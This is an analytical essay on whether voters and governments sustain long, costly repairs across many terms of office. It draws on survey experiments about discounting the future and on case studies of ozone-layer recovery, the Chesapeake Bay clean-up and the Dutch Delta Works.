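Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, so the questions alone did not create the preference. Respondents who had read ten reasons for favouring relief still supported prevention more strongly.

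The same survey asked people to judge imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending, nearly the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections. They found eleven since 1990 that dealt only with disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of these (82%), compared with 75% of all such legislative referendums. With so few cases, the comparison shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular. In California, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion told pollsters in 2006 that they would vote for a flood-prevention bond, and 64.3% of voters then did. This suggests that respondents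 answered honestly, although it is a single case and came soon after Katrina.

### Why the votes and the answers differ

The two bodies of evidence can both be right because researchers tell survey respondents that a governor has spent money on prevention, whereas voters in an ordinary campaign may not hear about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, but work on a levee in a dry year attracts few reporters. Gilens and colleagues think voters would reward prevention if they heard about it.

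Lack of news could explain the whole gap only if far fewer voters heard about preparedness than about relief. Suppose a policy wins votes in proportion to its value to the people who know about it, and that $1 of relief is worth $1 while $1 of preparedness is worth $15. A dollar of preparedness would then win as many votes as a dollar of relief even if only one-fifteenth as many people knew about it. Healy and Malhotra found no response even to the largest preparedness projects, which some voters must have noticed.

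But the supposition is doubtful, because people can know about a levee without knowing what it did for them. A farmer who receives a cheque knows the amount, while a family whose house stays dry does not know whether it would have flooded without the new levee, and may never think about it. The $15 is real, but most of it is avoided losses that nobody can identify. The benefits of long repairs seem easier to see, because people can compare a cleaner river with the dirty one they remember. That advantage weakens as memories fade, and it may be gone after a generation.

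Voters may also sincerely prefer prevention but still choose a president on the economy or party loyalty. The imaginary governors had no other policies to consider, so prevention could decide the choice. Legislators may also respond more to disaster victims, who strongly want relief, than to the broad public, which may only mildly favour prevention.

These findings are moderately encouraging for long repairs. Healy and Malhotra found that voters neither rewarded preparedness nor significantly punished it. A government can probably renew a repair programme without losing many votes, provided nobody makes an issue of the cost, but it can probably also cut the programme without losing many. When money is short, a repair that people approve of but do not vote on is easy to postpone, and postponement alone can mean the damage is never repaired.

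### Doubt that looks like impatience

Disaster spending involves delays of only a few years, so it doesn't show how people would judge a benefit due in thirty or a hundred years. Survey experiments can test this because their designers can attach any date to a policy.

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, tested whether the timing of a policy's consequences changes support for it. A first-person account on the political science site Good Authority appears to describe this experiment. In that account, respondents considered a reform that would impose immediate costs to avert a crisis in a public programme. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, others in forty. Support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away.

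This was mainly because respondents doubted that the benefits would ever come. Impatience explained little of it. Jacobs and Matthews distinguish doubt about whether the policy would work as intended over such a long period from doubt about whether later politicians would keep the commitment. The second doubt is about *p*, the chance of each renewal.

A voter who cares as much about a benefit in forty years as about one in five may still count the later one for less, because she doubts the policy will last. If terms last four years and she believes each new government has a 90% chance of continuing the policy, a benefit five years away has to survive one renewal, so she counts it at 90% of its full value. A benefit forty years away has to survive ten renewals, so she counts it at 35%. She appears to discount the future at about 2.6% a year, but this reflects only her doubt about renewal.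 If she thought the chance of each renewal was 98%, the two figures would be 98% and 82%, and she would seem much more far-sighted.

Governments can reduce voters' doubts about whether the benefits of a long-term investment will arrive more easily than they can reduce voters' impatience. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argued in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that support for public investment depends on the institutions that carry it out, because these affect how confident people are in the benefits. Long-term investments were more popular when a more trusted institution ran them, and when rules reserved the money for its stated purpose. A protected fund may therefore make voters more willing to pay for a long repair, as well as making the money harder to divert.

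Voters' doubt that a repair will be finished can help make it fail, just as officials' pessimism can, because a government has less reason to continue a repair that voters have given up on. Public scepticism is therefore weaker evidence that a repair will fail than it seems, since it might disappear if the first few renewals went well.

Not all the evidence favours doubt over impatience. Bechtel and Mannino found that more patient respondents gave more to preparedness, though the most and least patient groups differed by only about two percentage points. They measured patience with standard survey questions, and *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that such questions tend to mix people's attitudes to time with their attitudes to risk. Some of the "patient" respondents may just have been less worried that the benefit would never appear. Political trust did not predict how much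 respondents gave to preparedness, though one might expect it to if doubt about politicians were the main obstacle. But people can distrust politicians in general and still expect them to maintain a dam, so this is weak evidence against Jacobs and Matthews.

### Benefits after one's own death

In February 2019, researchers in Finland tested how quickly support for a policy falls as its benefits are delayed. They showed 830 adults seven pairs of invented policies and asked them to choose one from each pair. The policies varied at random in when the benefits would come, cost, subject, likely success and several other features. With this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

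Policies whose benefits were due in five to ten years were as popular as those with benefits due within two, even though the longer delay spans at least two Finnish electoral terms. Only a delay of 20 to 30 years made a policy less likely to be chosen, by 3.7 percentage points. A large tax rise lowered the chance by about 19 points, and disagreement between politicians and experts lowered it by about six. Respondents with high political trust did not differ reliably from the rest, but there were only 87 of them, too few for a firm conclusion.

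If these answers are a guide to how people vote, the electoral test is wrong to assume that voters look no further than the next election. A delay of a whole generation would put them off less than hearing that experts disagree with politicians. For a government planning a long repair, agreement between scientists and ministers might be worth more than finishing ten years earlier.

Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, extended the delay to a century. He tested whether people prefer earlier benefits because they hope to be alive to see them. If so, support should drop sharply once a benefit would arrive after the respondent's death, and change much less with delay before or after that point. Barnfield registered his plan in advance and recruited 2,405 people in Britain in three age groups. Each chose between pairs of policies that would save between 500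 and 100,000 British lives, at various costs and after various delays.

People preferred earlier benefits, but he found no extra drop in support when the benefits would arrive after the end of their expected lives, which he assumed to be at about 75 to 85. The delays he tested are unevenly spaced, so the results are easier to compare as a fall in support per decade.

| Age group | Delays compared | Death expected between them? | Fall in support, in points | Fall per decade |
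|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 and 65 years | yes | 4 | 2.7 |
| 20–34 | 65 and 100 years | no | 12 | 3.4 |
| 35–54 | 30 and 50 years | yes | 7 | 3.5 |
| 35–54 | 65 and 100 years | no | 10 | 2.9 |
| 55 and over | 10 and 30 years | yes | 10 | 5.0 |
| 55 and over | 30 and 50 years | no | 9 | 4.5 |
| 55 and over | 65 and 100 years | no | 8 | 2.3 |

Among the youngest respondents, support fell more slowly around their expected time of death than after it. Among the oldest, it fell slightly faster around that time, but kept falling at nearly the same rate for the next twenty years. Parents and non-parents gave similar answers, as did people on the left and right. Barnfield concludes that selfishness does not explain the preference for earlier benefits and suggests that doubt about long-term promises might.

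One argument for the generational test is that people will not pay for a repair they will not live to see. Barnfield's respondents were less willing to pay for benefits that would come after their deaths than for earlier ones, but apparently only because those benefits were further off. They would see little difference between a repair that takes 25 years and one that takes 35, even if they would die in between. Voters' preferences therefore give no reason to draw a line at one generation, and any such line would need another basis, such as the loss of people who know how to do the work.

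Another of Barnfield's results shows that people do not ignore the distant future, though they may still discount it heavily. Respondents much preferred policies that would save 100,000 lives in the distant future to policies that would save 500 within their own lifetimes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/130 of a life saved today, so 100,000 of them would still count for more than 500 lives today.

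All these experiments also make long policies look easier than they are. Respondents choose once and pay nothing. A real repair needs money every year, and people who would have chosen it in year one may feel differently in year fifteen, when the taxes are familiar and the results are still far off. No experiment described here follows the same people through a series of renewals. The experiments can show that the public would not be indifferent to a long repair when a government first proposed it, but historical cases are better evidence of whether people would keep supporting it.

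### What politicians think voters want

Voters do not renew programmes themselves, so their patience helps only if politicians know about it, and many apparently do not. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor on American state legislators, who wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. When the same researchers told members of the public what their state was spending on relief and prevention, the average respondent thought it should spend about six times as much on both.

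Politicians' beliefs about how far ahead voters look seem to affect their decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas studied local elected officials in Canada and found more support for longer-term investment among those who believed that voters do not focus on the short term. Barnfield concludes from the same research that politicians favour the short term if they think citizens want them to.

Such a correlation has at least two explanations. Officials may hold back because they fear voters, or they may prefer quick results for their own reasons and find it convenient to think that voters demand them. Better information about voters would lengthen politicians' horizons only if the first explanation is right. An experiment by Mullin and Hansen, also cited by Gilens and colleagues, offers some support for the first explanation. The researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper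 had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to back repairs that required a substantial tax increase. Politicians seem to adjust when they expect the public to be watching, but the study concerned a failure that had already happened and does not show how long the effect lasted.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the prevention study, says officials are wrong to assume that voters will not reward prevention spending or may even punish it. He says a backlash is unlikely if the money is not wasted, both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. His claim about punishment fits both the election returns and the surveys. His claim about rewards is less secure, because it depends on surveys about hypothetical governors, and real presidents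 have not received such a reward.

For long repairs, politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters may be a bigger problem than voters' impatience. A politician who underestimates public support will not propose the repair, or will quietly let it lapse, so no election will reveal the mistake. But it should be much easier to tell legislators what their constituents think than to teach a whole electorate to be patient.

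### Too little repair, even with patient voters

Even if voters were perfectly patient and knew exactly what each policy does, and politicians knew this, governments might still spend too little on anything that lasts. In some theoretical models cited by Gilens and colleagues, something similar happens because voters fear that officials will misuse prevention money. But even honest officials can face the wrong incentives, as a simple example shows.

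Suppose a government can build a flood wall that costs $100 per voter and will save each voter $1,500 over its life. On election day, a forward-looking voter compares what life will be like under the government and under the opposition. Once built, the wall will stand whoever wins, so even if she is glad to have it, it gives her no reason to prefer the government. If the government cares only about winning, it will spend the $100 on something else.

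Voters might still reward a government for a wall it has already built, for two reasons. They may see the wall as a sign of competence and expect the same government to build other useful things. Or they may reward past services out of gratitude, even when doing so makes no difference to their future. The flooded districts on the Elbe suggest that such gratitude exists. It is useful in this example because it gives politicians more reason to serve voters than they would have if voters looked only ahead.

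An unfinished repair creates a different incentive. Suppose a repair needs one more renewal, after which it will be worth $1,000 to each voter. The government that began it has an 89% chance of renewing it and the opposition has an 82% chance, which are roughly the four-year survival rates of American agencies under friendly and unfriendly presidents. The repair's expected value to a voter is then $890 under the government and $820 under the opposition. This gives her a $70 reason to re-elect the government, which would disappear if both parties were certain to renew the repair.

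The government could also pass a law that raises the chance of renewal to 0.95 whichever party wins. If the two parties are equally likely to win, the law raises the expected value of the repair from $855 to $950, so every voter gains $95. But the government loses its $70 advantage, because the repair is now worth the same under both parties. A party that wanted only votes would start the repair, warn voters that its opponents might not renew it, and not pass the law.

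The government has this electoral advantage only if the opposition is less committed to the repair. If both parties would continue at the same rate, the government loses nothing by protecting the repair. The advantage also matters little to a government that expects to lose, and if that government cares about the repair at all, its best way to save the work is to bind the next government. On this reasoning, the strongest protection for long repairs should come from parties that agree with each other or from governments that expect to lose office, and a confident government facing a hostile opposition should be the least likely to provide it.

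## The ozone layer: a repair lasting about eighty years

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. By the 1980s, industrial chemicals had thinned it badly, especially over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of those chemicals, and in 2022 scientists expected the Antarctic part of the layer to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. This damage would have counted as practically irreversible from the start under the electoral test, yet the repair has been under way for 39 years.

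### Why recovery is slow

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They barely react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winter wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and that clouds forming in this air help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone.

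CFC-11, once common in foam, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, and CFC-12, a refrigerant, about 102 years. If all emissions stopped, the fraction left after *t* years would be e^(−*t*/lifetime), so half the CFC-11 would be gone after 36 years and half the CFC-12 after 71. No government could have finished this repair within one term by spending more. In practice, old refrigerators and foam also go on leaking for decades.

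### Twenty terms and three generations

Scientists warned of the danger well before they saw the damage. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, called for intensive research in a 1975 statement (WMO, 2025). In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen steeply. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

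The original Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Even with that cut, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising, so the ozone layer would not have recovered. The amendments of 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and in 2010 for poorer ones.

A UN-backed panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. The table uses the dates from the panel's 2022 assessment, as given in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, and counts years from 1987. All the dates assume that current policies continue.

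| Region | Return to 1980 levels | Years from 1987 | Four-year terms | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the world | about 2040 | 53 | 13 | about 2 |
| Arctic | about 2045 | 58 | 14 or 15 | about 2 |
| Antarctic | about 2066 | 79 | 20 | about 3 |

The exact years can be checked in the 2026 edition. Its executive summary is out and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, scientists at NOAA and NASA still expected recovery later this century.

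The expected date of Antarctic recovery has slipped before, from around 2050 in the 2002 assessment to about 2065 in the 2006 edition. The CFC ban simply stayed in force, whereas a clean-up running fifteen years late would have needed three or four more governments to pay for it.

Year-to-year results would also have been a weak argument for funding. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The difference was mostly due to weather, since an unusually strong polar vortex prolonged ozone loss in 2026. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000, but voters cannot see the ozone loss that was avoided. The underlying recovery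 is steady but slow. Since peaking around 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level.

### Why the ban has held

The explanation is mainly that the ozone layer is recovering naturally under a standing ban, which makes a large difference over twenty terms. If a repair had an 86% chance of surviving each term, the average for American federal agencies, it would have about a 5% chance of lasting all twenty. If the chance per term were 99%, roughly the rate for American state policies that narrowly won a referendum, it would have an 82% chance.

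Even a 99% chance per term of keeping the ban looks too low when several countries have to keep it. If ten large producers each had that chance independently, the chance that all ten would keep the ban for twenty terms would be only 13%. But their decisions are linked, because the Protocol prohibits its members from trading in CFCs with countries outside it. As each country joined, the market open to non-members shrank, and eventually every country joined. A single breach also delays the recovery rather than ending it.

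The ban was also cheap to keep. Most of the cost fell early, while the threat was in the news, because a refrigerator factory that has converted to another coolant does not have to convert again the next year. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported a phase-out in 1988. The firms that make the new coolant would lose money if CFCs came back, so they have an interest in keeping the ban.

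Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as substitutes, do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase them down as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

Poorer countries had less reason to pay for damage that richer ones had mostly caused. The Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, helps them meet their obligations through projects that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. Nobody can say how much the fund, the trade rules or the substitutes each contributed, because all of them were in place within a few years of each other and there is no other ozone layer for comparison.

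The 1987 decision is also limited evidence that politicians will pay for slow repairs. They were stopping damage that was getting worse, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of the cuts to the United States would exceed the costs even if it acted alone, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Those benefits lay well beyond the next election, so the decision does count against the electoral test. But the ban that prevented further loss also allowed the layer to recover at no extra cost, so no government had to decide whether recovery by itself was worth paying for. Someone deciding whether to clean up a polluted river after the factory has closed does have to make that decision.

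### CFC-11 after 2012

A ban that remains in force can still fail if people break it. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

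Remote stations could detect the rise in emissions but could not locate the source precisely. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached foam manufacturers in China, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

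The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. Axios' *UN report* (2023), on the 2022 assessment, says that the rogue emissions came primarily from factories in north-eastern China and had declined significantly since 2018. "Primarily" may be a little strong, given the range Rigby's team found, and nobody has firmly located the source of the rest of the emissions.

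The monitoring worked well, but partly through luck. NOAA had measured CFC-11 since the late 1970s, and without that long record the change in slope would have meant little. Even so, the increase went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. The stations that located the source happened to be downwind of the factories. If no station had been nearby, scientists would have known that someone was cheating but would have had far more trouble finding out who.

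The delay did limited harm because the atmosphere already held so much CFC-11. Sandip Dhomse and colleagues calculated in 2019 that ten years of such production for foam would postpone the end of the ozone hole by a few years, while much larger emissions that never stopped would postpone it by well over a decade. Monitoring therefore has to be frequent enough to catch a violation within several years. A short gap in the measurements would be tolerable, but a permanent one would not, because manufacturers returned to CFC-11 to save money and that incentive will persist.

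### What still needs renewing

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Factories may still use these chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products. The parties exempted this use on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that leakage is about 3.6% of production and find that feedstock use is growing. If leakage continues at that rate, recovery in the middle latitudes could be delayed by 7 years (range 6 to 11).

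MIT's account of the same study puts the return to 1980 conditions at 2066 with 0.5% leakage and 2073 with 3.6%. The UN's date for most of the world is about 2040, presumably because it refers to ozone itself, which other changes in the atmosphere also affect, while the study tracks the chemicals. The seven-year delay caused by the higher leakage is more useful than either of the study's dates. Eliminating the last 0.5% would gain only one more year, so most of the benefit would come from cutting leakage at the leaky plants to the 0.5% assumed in the exemption.

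The parties have been slow to deal with this. At their November 2025 meeting they postponed decisions on feedstocks and on strengthening the treaty's institutions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A year later they again failed to agree on better licensing and measures against illegal trade. The existing bans remain in force, but the industry can change faster than the rules.

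Nitrous oxide may be even harder to control. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed a request for more information on the gas, arguing that it is the last ozone-depleting substance the Protocol does not control. Lesotho withdrew the proposal at once, but delegates still had a heated debate, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Much of the nitrous oxide from human activity comes from fertiliser and manure, for which farmers have no substitute comparable to a new coolant. Controlling it would show whether the treaty can work without the cheap substitutes that helped so much with CFCs.

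Monitoring the repair requires staff and equipment every year, but the global network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. They accepted that the matter was important but adopted no decision because they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also considered another unexplained gap between reported and observed emissions, this time of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

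The Multilateral Fund also depends on repeated decisions, and its record is better. Donors have refilled it every three years since its first budget ran out in 1993, twelve times in all. They agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over, compared with $965 million for the previous three years. The smaller total does not necessarily mean weaker commitment, since the fund had not spent all its money.

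Twelve renewals in a row are limited evidence that governments will keep paying for a long repair, because even if each had only a 90% chance, all twelve would succeed 28% of the time. The sums are also small. Donors' new contributions for 2027–2029 total $120 million a year, less than the $195 million a year that the United States alone used to spend on disaster preparedness. Much of the money pays for one-time factory conversions, so the fund can shrink as the work is done, long before the ozone layer has recovered. Governments would have to commit much more to a repair that costs billions every year until it is finished.

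## Chesapeake Bay and the Dutch flood defences

The clean-up of Chesapeake Bay and the Dutch flood defences have both needed large sums every year for decades, and successive governments have had to agree to keep paying. The Dutch government rebuilt its defences after a disastrous flood in 1953, completing the main works in 44 years. The clean-up of Chesapeake Bay, the largest estuary in the United States, began in 1983. It is now 43 years old, and the governments in charge of it have missed three successive deadlines.

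### Always ten to fifteen years away

Rivers carry nitrogen and phosphorus into the bay from farms, sewage works and city streets in six states. These nutrients feed algae, which cloud the water and deprive underwater grasses of light. When the algae die, the bacteria that break them down use up oxygen, and fish and crabs have to leave or suffocate. Restoring the bay means getting enough light and oxygen back into the water for grasses, fish and crabs to thrive again.

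Maryland, Virginia, Pennsylvania, the District of Columbia and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed in 1983 to work together on the bay's pollution, but set no numerical target. In 1987 they promised to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus entering the bay by 40% by 2000. They missed that date, and in 2000 they promised in a new agreement to get the bay off the federal list of polluted waters by 2010. In December 2010, with that goal out of reach, the EPA set legally binding limits, known as a Total Maximum Daily Load. The states had to cut nitrogen and phosphorus by roughly a quarter, and had until 2025 to put all the necessary measures in place. A further agreement in 2014 set voluntary benchmarks for its members to meet by 2025, according to WMRA (2025), a Virginia public radio station.

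The members also missed the 2025 pollution goals. On 2 December 2025 they approved a revised agreement with four goals and 21 outcomes (Chesapeake Bay Program, *Chesapeake Executive Council Approves Revised Watershed Agreement*). Most of the outcomes are due by 2040, with a check in 2033 (Office of the Governor of Maryland, *Governor Moore and Chesapeake Bay Program Executive Council Approve Revised Agreement*). These include the cuts in nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment (Baltimore Fishbowl, 2025).

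| Set in | Main pollution target | Deadline | Years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | none in figures | none | – |
| 1987 | 40% less nitrogen and phosphorus | 2000 | 13 |
| 2000 | off the federal list of polluted waters | 2010 | 10 |
| 2010 | all measures in place to meet binding limits | 2025 | 15 |
| 2014 | voluntary benchmarks | 2025 | 11 |
| 2025 | voluntary reductions | 2040 | 15 |

For almost forty years, the members have set each new official date ten to fifteen years ahead. That is close enough to sound serious, but few of the governors who sign will still be in office when the date arrives. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, whose state bars governors from consecutive terms, approved the 2040 deadlines at his last meeting. The BayNet's *Chesapeake Bay leaders approve cleanup plan they call achievable* (2025) notes that the new date is 57 years after the first agreement. That is about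 14 four-year terms, or two generations.

### Slow water and weak measures

The Chesapeake Bay Program estimates that the measures in place by 2023 were enough to achieve a little under 60% of the nitrogen cut required since 2010 and about two thirds of the phosphorus cut. These estimates come from a computer model that assumes each measure works about as well as expected. Water monitoring shows less progress. About 27% of the bay's tidal waters met the quality standards in the mid-1980s. The share rose to about 42% in 2015–2017 but fell to about 30% in 2020–2022, partly because very wet weather in 2018 and 2019 washed more pollution off the land.

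Part of the gap is due to delay. According to the US Geological Survey, about half the nitrogen in the streams that feed the bay gets there through groundwater, which typically takes around ten years and sometimes more than fifty. If farmers in one valley stopped using surplus fertiliser today, the nitrogen in surface runoff would fall within a year or so. With a typical delay of ten years for the other half, the streams would show only about three quarters of the full effect after a decade. Phosphorus clings to soil and can sit in stream beds for years before a flood moves it. Some of the recovery that governments have already paid for is therefore still to come, and it will come whoever is in office, provided farmers keep their fertiliser use down.

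This makes it hard to judge the programme. If the water is no better after ten years, the measures may have failed or the groundwater may predate them, and an official who has done little can blame the groundwater. In 2023 the programme's scientific advisers concluded that the delay was only part of the problem, because efforts to reduce run-off from farmland had fallen short and the measures might work less well than the model assumed. The delay also adds to the doubts about long-term policies described earlier, since voters who see no improvement have little reason to expect one.

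The partners are revising the pollution targets. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen, members of Congress noted that the draft of the new agreement gave the partners until December 2030 to set new targets using an updated model. They asked the partners to explain how the draft's dates fit with the binding limits set in 2010. This matters because the partners could extend a voluntary deadline by agreement, but the limits rest on federal law.

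### A programme that survives without finishing

The Chesapeake Bay clean-up has lasted 43 years, much longer than most federal efforts. The average federal agency has about a one-in-five chance of lasting that long. The clean-up has continued through eleven presidential elections and many more changes of governor.

Judging by Chesapeake Bay, the endurance test seems too lenient, because an effort can last for generations and still be too weak to finish the repair. New houses, roads and livestock add pollution every year, so a programme that only just offsets the added pollution makes no headway, much like a repair that works only every second year in the interruption formula. The test should therefore measure how long a strong enough effort will last.

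The lack of penalties may even have helped the programme survive. The bay agreements are voluntary, and a governor who expects no penalty for missing a target has little reason to refuse to sign. Inside Climate News' *After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline* describes the new agreement as another bet on voluntary measures. Results have been better where the law has had force. Sewage works need federal permits to discharge into rivers, and as a group they met their 2025 limits about ten years early. But federal law leaves run-off from most farms to the states, and farms account for most of the pollution cuts still to be made.

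The clean-up is harder to enforce because it involves several governments. Pennsylvania has no shoreline on the bay, but its largest river, the Susquehanna, supplies about half of the bay's fresh water. Pennsylvania's farmers would pay much of the cost of a clean-up that would mostly benefit Maryland and Virginia. In 2020 Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia sued the EPA for failing to make Pennsylvania and New York do their share. The parties settled in 2023.

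But the same arrangement may protect the funding. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed ending the EPA's funding for the bay, then $73 million a year, but Congress kept paying. The bay's six states elect both Republicans and Democrats to Congress, so proposals to cut the programme meet opposition from both parties. The BayNet reported that federal funding was again uncertain when the programme's members approved the new agreement in 2025. The EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, praised the programme and tied it to President Trump's agenda, but the administration's 2026 budget request proposed eliminating the Geological Survey's ecosystems programme, which supports much of the research on the bay. Losing that research would make it even harder to tell whether the bay's recovery is slow or has failed.

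### The Delta Works, 1953 to 1997

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands, killing 1,836 people. Crews took about nine months to repair the dikes, closing the last breach that November. The government had meanwhile appointed a commission to work out how to prevent another such flood. The commission proposed damming most of the region's sea inlets to shorten the coastline the dikes had to defend. Parliament made the plan law in the Delta Act of 1958, and the planners expected the work to take about 25 years.

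The first storm barrier, on the Hollandse IJssel river, came into use in 1958, and by the early 1970s engineers had closed most of the inlets. The last big one, the Eastern Scheldt, was due to follow in 1978, but fishermen and environmentalists objected that a dam would destroy its tidal habitats and shellfish beds. The government switched to a far more expensive barrier, with gates that close only in storms, and it opened in 1986. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a later addition, completed the system in 1997. Estimates of the total cost vary with the price year and the works included, but run to several billion euros.

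The programme took 44 years and lasted through twelve general elections, even though almost all of its work was preparedness, which has won American presidents no detectable votes. The delay at the Eastern Scheldt shows that a long programme can survive a major change of plan if its goal stays fixed. Dutch politicians argued over how to protect the coast, but hardly anyone proposed leaving it unprotected.

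### Who proposes, who pays and who can change the plan

A second Delta Act, which took effect in 2012, now governs the defences. It created a yearly Delta Programme, a Delta Fund to pay for it and a Delta Commissioner to oversee it.

The commissioner, a government official, proposes a programme every year for flood protection, fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather. The Water Act requires the cabinet to say how it takes account of his advice. According to a note from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, the infrastructure ministry, the cabinet does this by sending the programme to both houses of parliament on budget day, together with the Delta Fund's budget. The commissioner cannot spend the money himself, but he can make ministers respond publicly and on a fixed date.

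Most of the fund's money comes from the infrastructure ministry's budget, according to the fund's annual report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The fund therefore depends on a transfer that parliament approves each year, whereas West Germany's postwar levy raised its own revenue. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the fund is worth €2.1 billion in both 2026 and 2027. The country spends just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing, according to DutchNews.nl's *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The fund is only about a fifth of that. Much of the rest comes from the water boards, elected regional authorities that levy their own taxes, which a national cabinet could not simply abolish to save money.

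The Delta Fund is planned more than three terms of office ahead. In 2016 the minister extended it to 2030, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund continued up to and including 2030* (2016). The 2026 budget on Rijksfinanciën, the finance ministry's budget website, itemises changes up to 2039, so the planning horizon stays about 14 years away. The Chesapeake partners also look 10 to 15 years ahead, but the Dutch have a budget for every year of that period.

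Even so, the money does not cover the whole plan. The Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* puts the funds available until 2050 at €27.4 billion and the need at €30.8 billion, a shortfall of 11%. Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Hoofdlijnen Deltaprogramma 2026* gives milestones for the share of people behind the dikes who have basic flood protection, which rises from 80% in 2020 to 83% by 2030 and 100% by 2050. That is 0.3 percentage points a year until 2030 and 0.85 a year afterwards. There may be good engineering reasons for this, since protection counts only once a whole stretch of dike is finished, but the plan leaves most of the remaining work to future governments.

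The commissioner reviews the whole strategy every six years. Teodoro, Doorn and colleagues (2022), in *Flexibility for intergenerational justice in climate resilience decision-making*, defend this sort of planning as fair to later generations. They measure flexibility by the number of feasible and acceptable courses of action that a decision leaves open, and they favour small, reversible steps over a fixed long-term strategy. The Dutch system combines this flexibility with the need to bind later governments by fixing the goal and the procedure while leaving the methods open to change. Teodoro and colleagues concede that keeping options open does not guarantee the resources to use them, so a government in 2045 may have several good plans for the coast but too little money for any of them.

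### The review and the cuts of 2026

The second six-yearly review appeared in September 2026. DutchNews.nl reported that in that summer's drought the Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years and ministers had declared a water shortage. The commissioner, Co Verdaas, concluded that the country could not continue on its present course and should at least double its water spending to 2% of GDP. Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) adds that the country should start preparing new Delta Works now, partly to replace the 29-year-old Maeslant barrier. According to Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), the storm surge barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century. Flood protection has no final year, so the completion in 1997 ended only one round of building.

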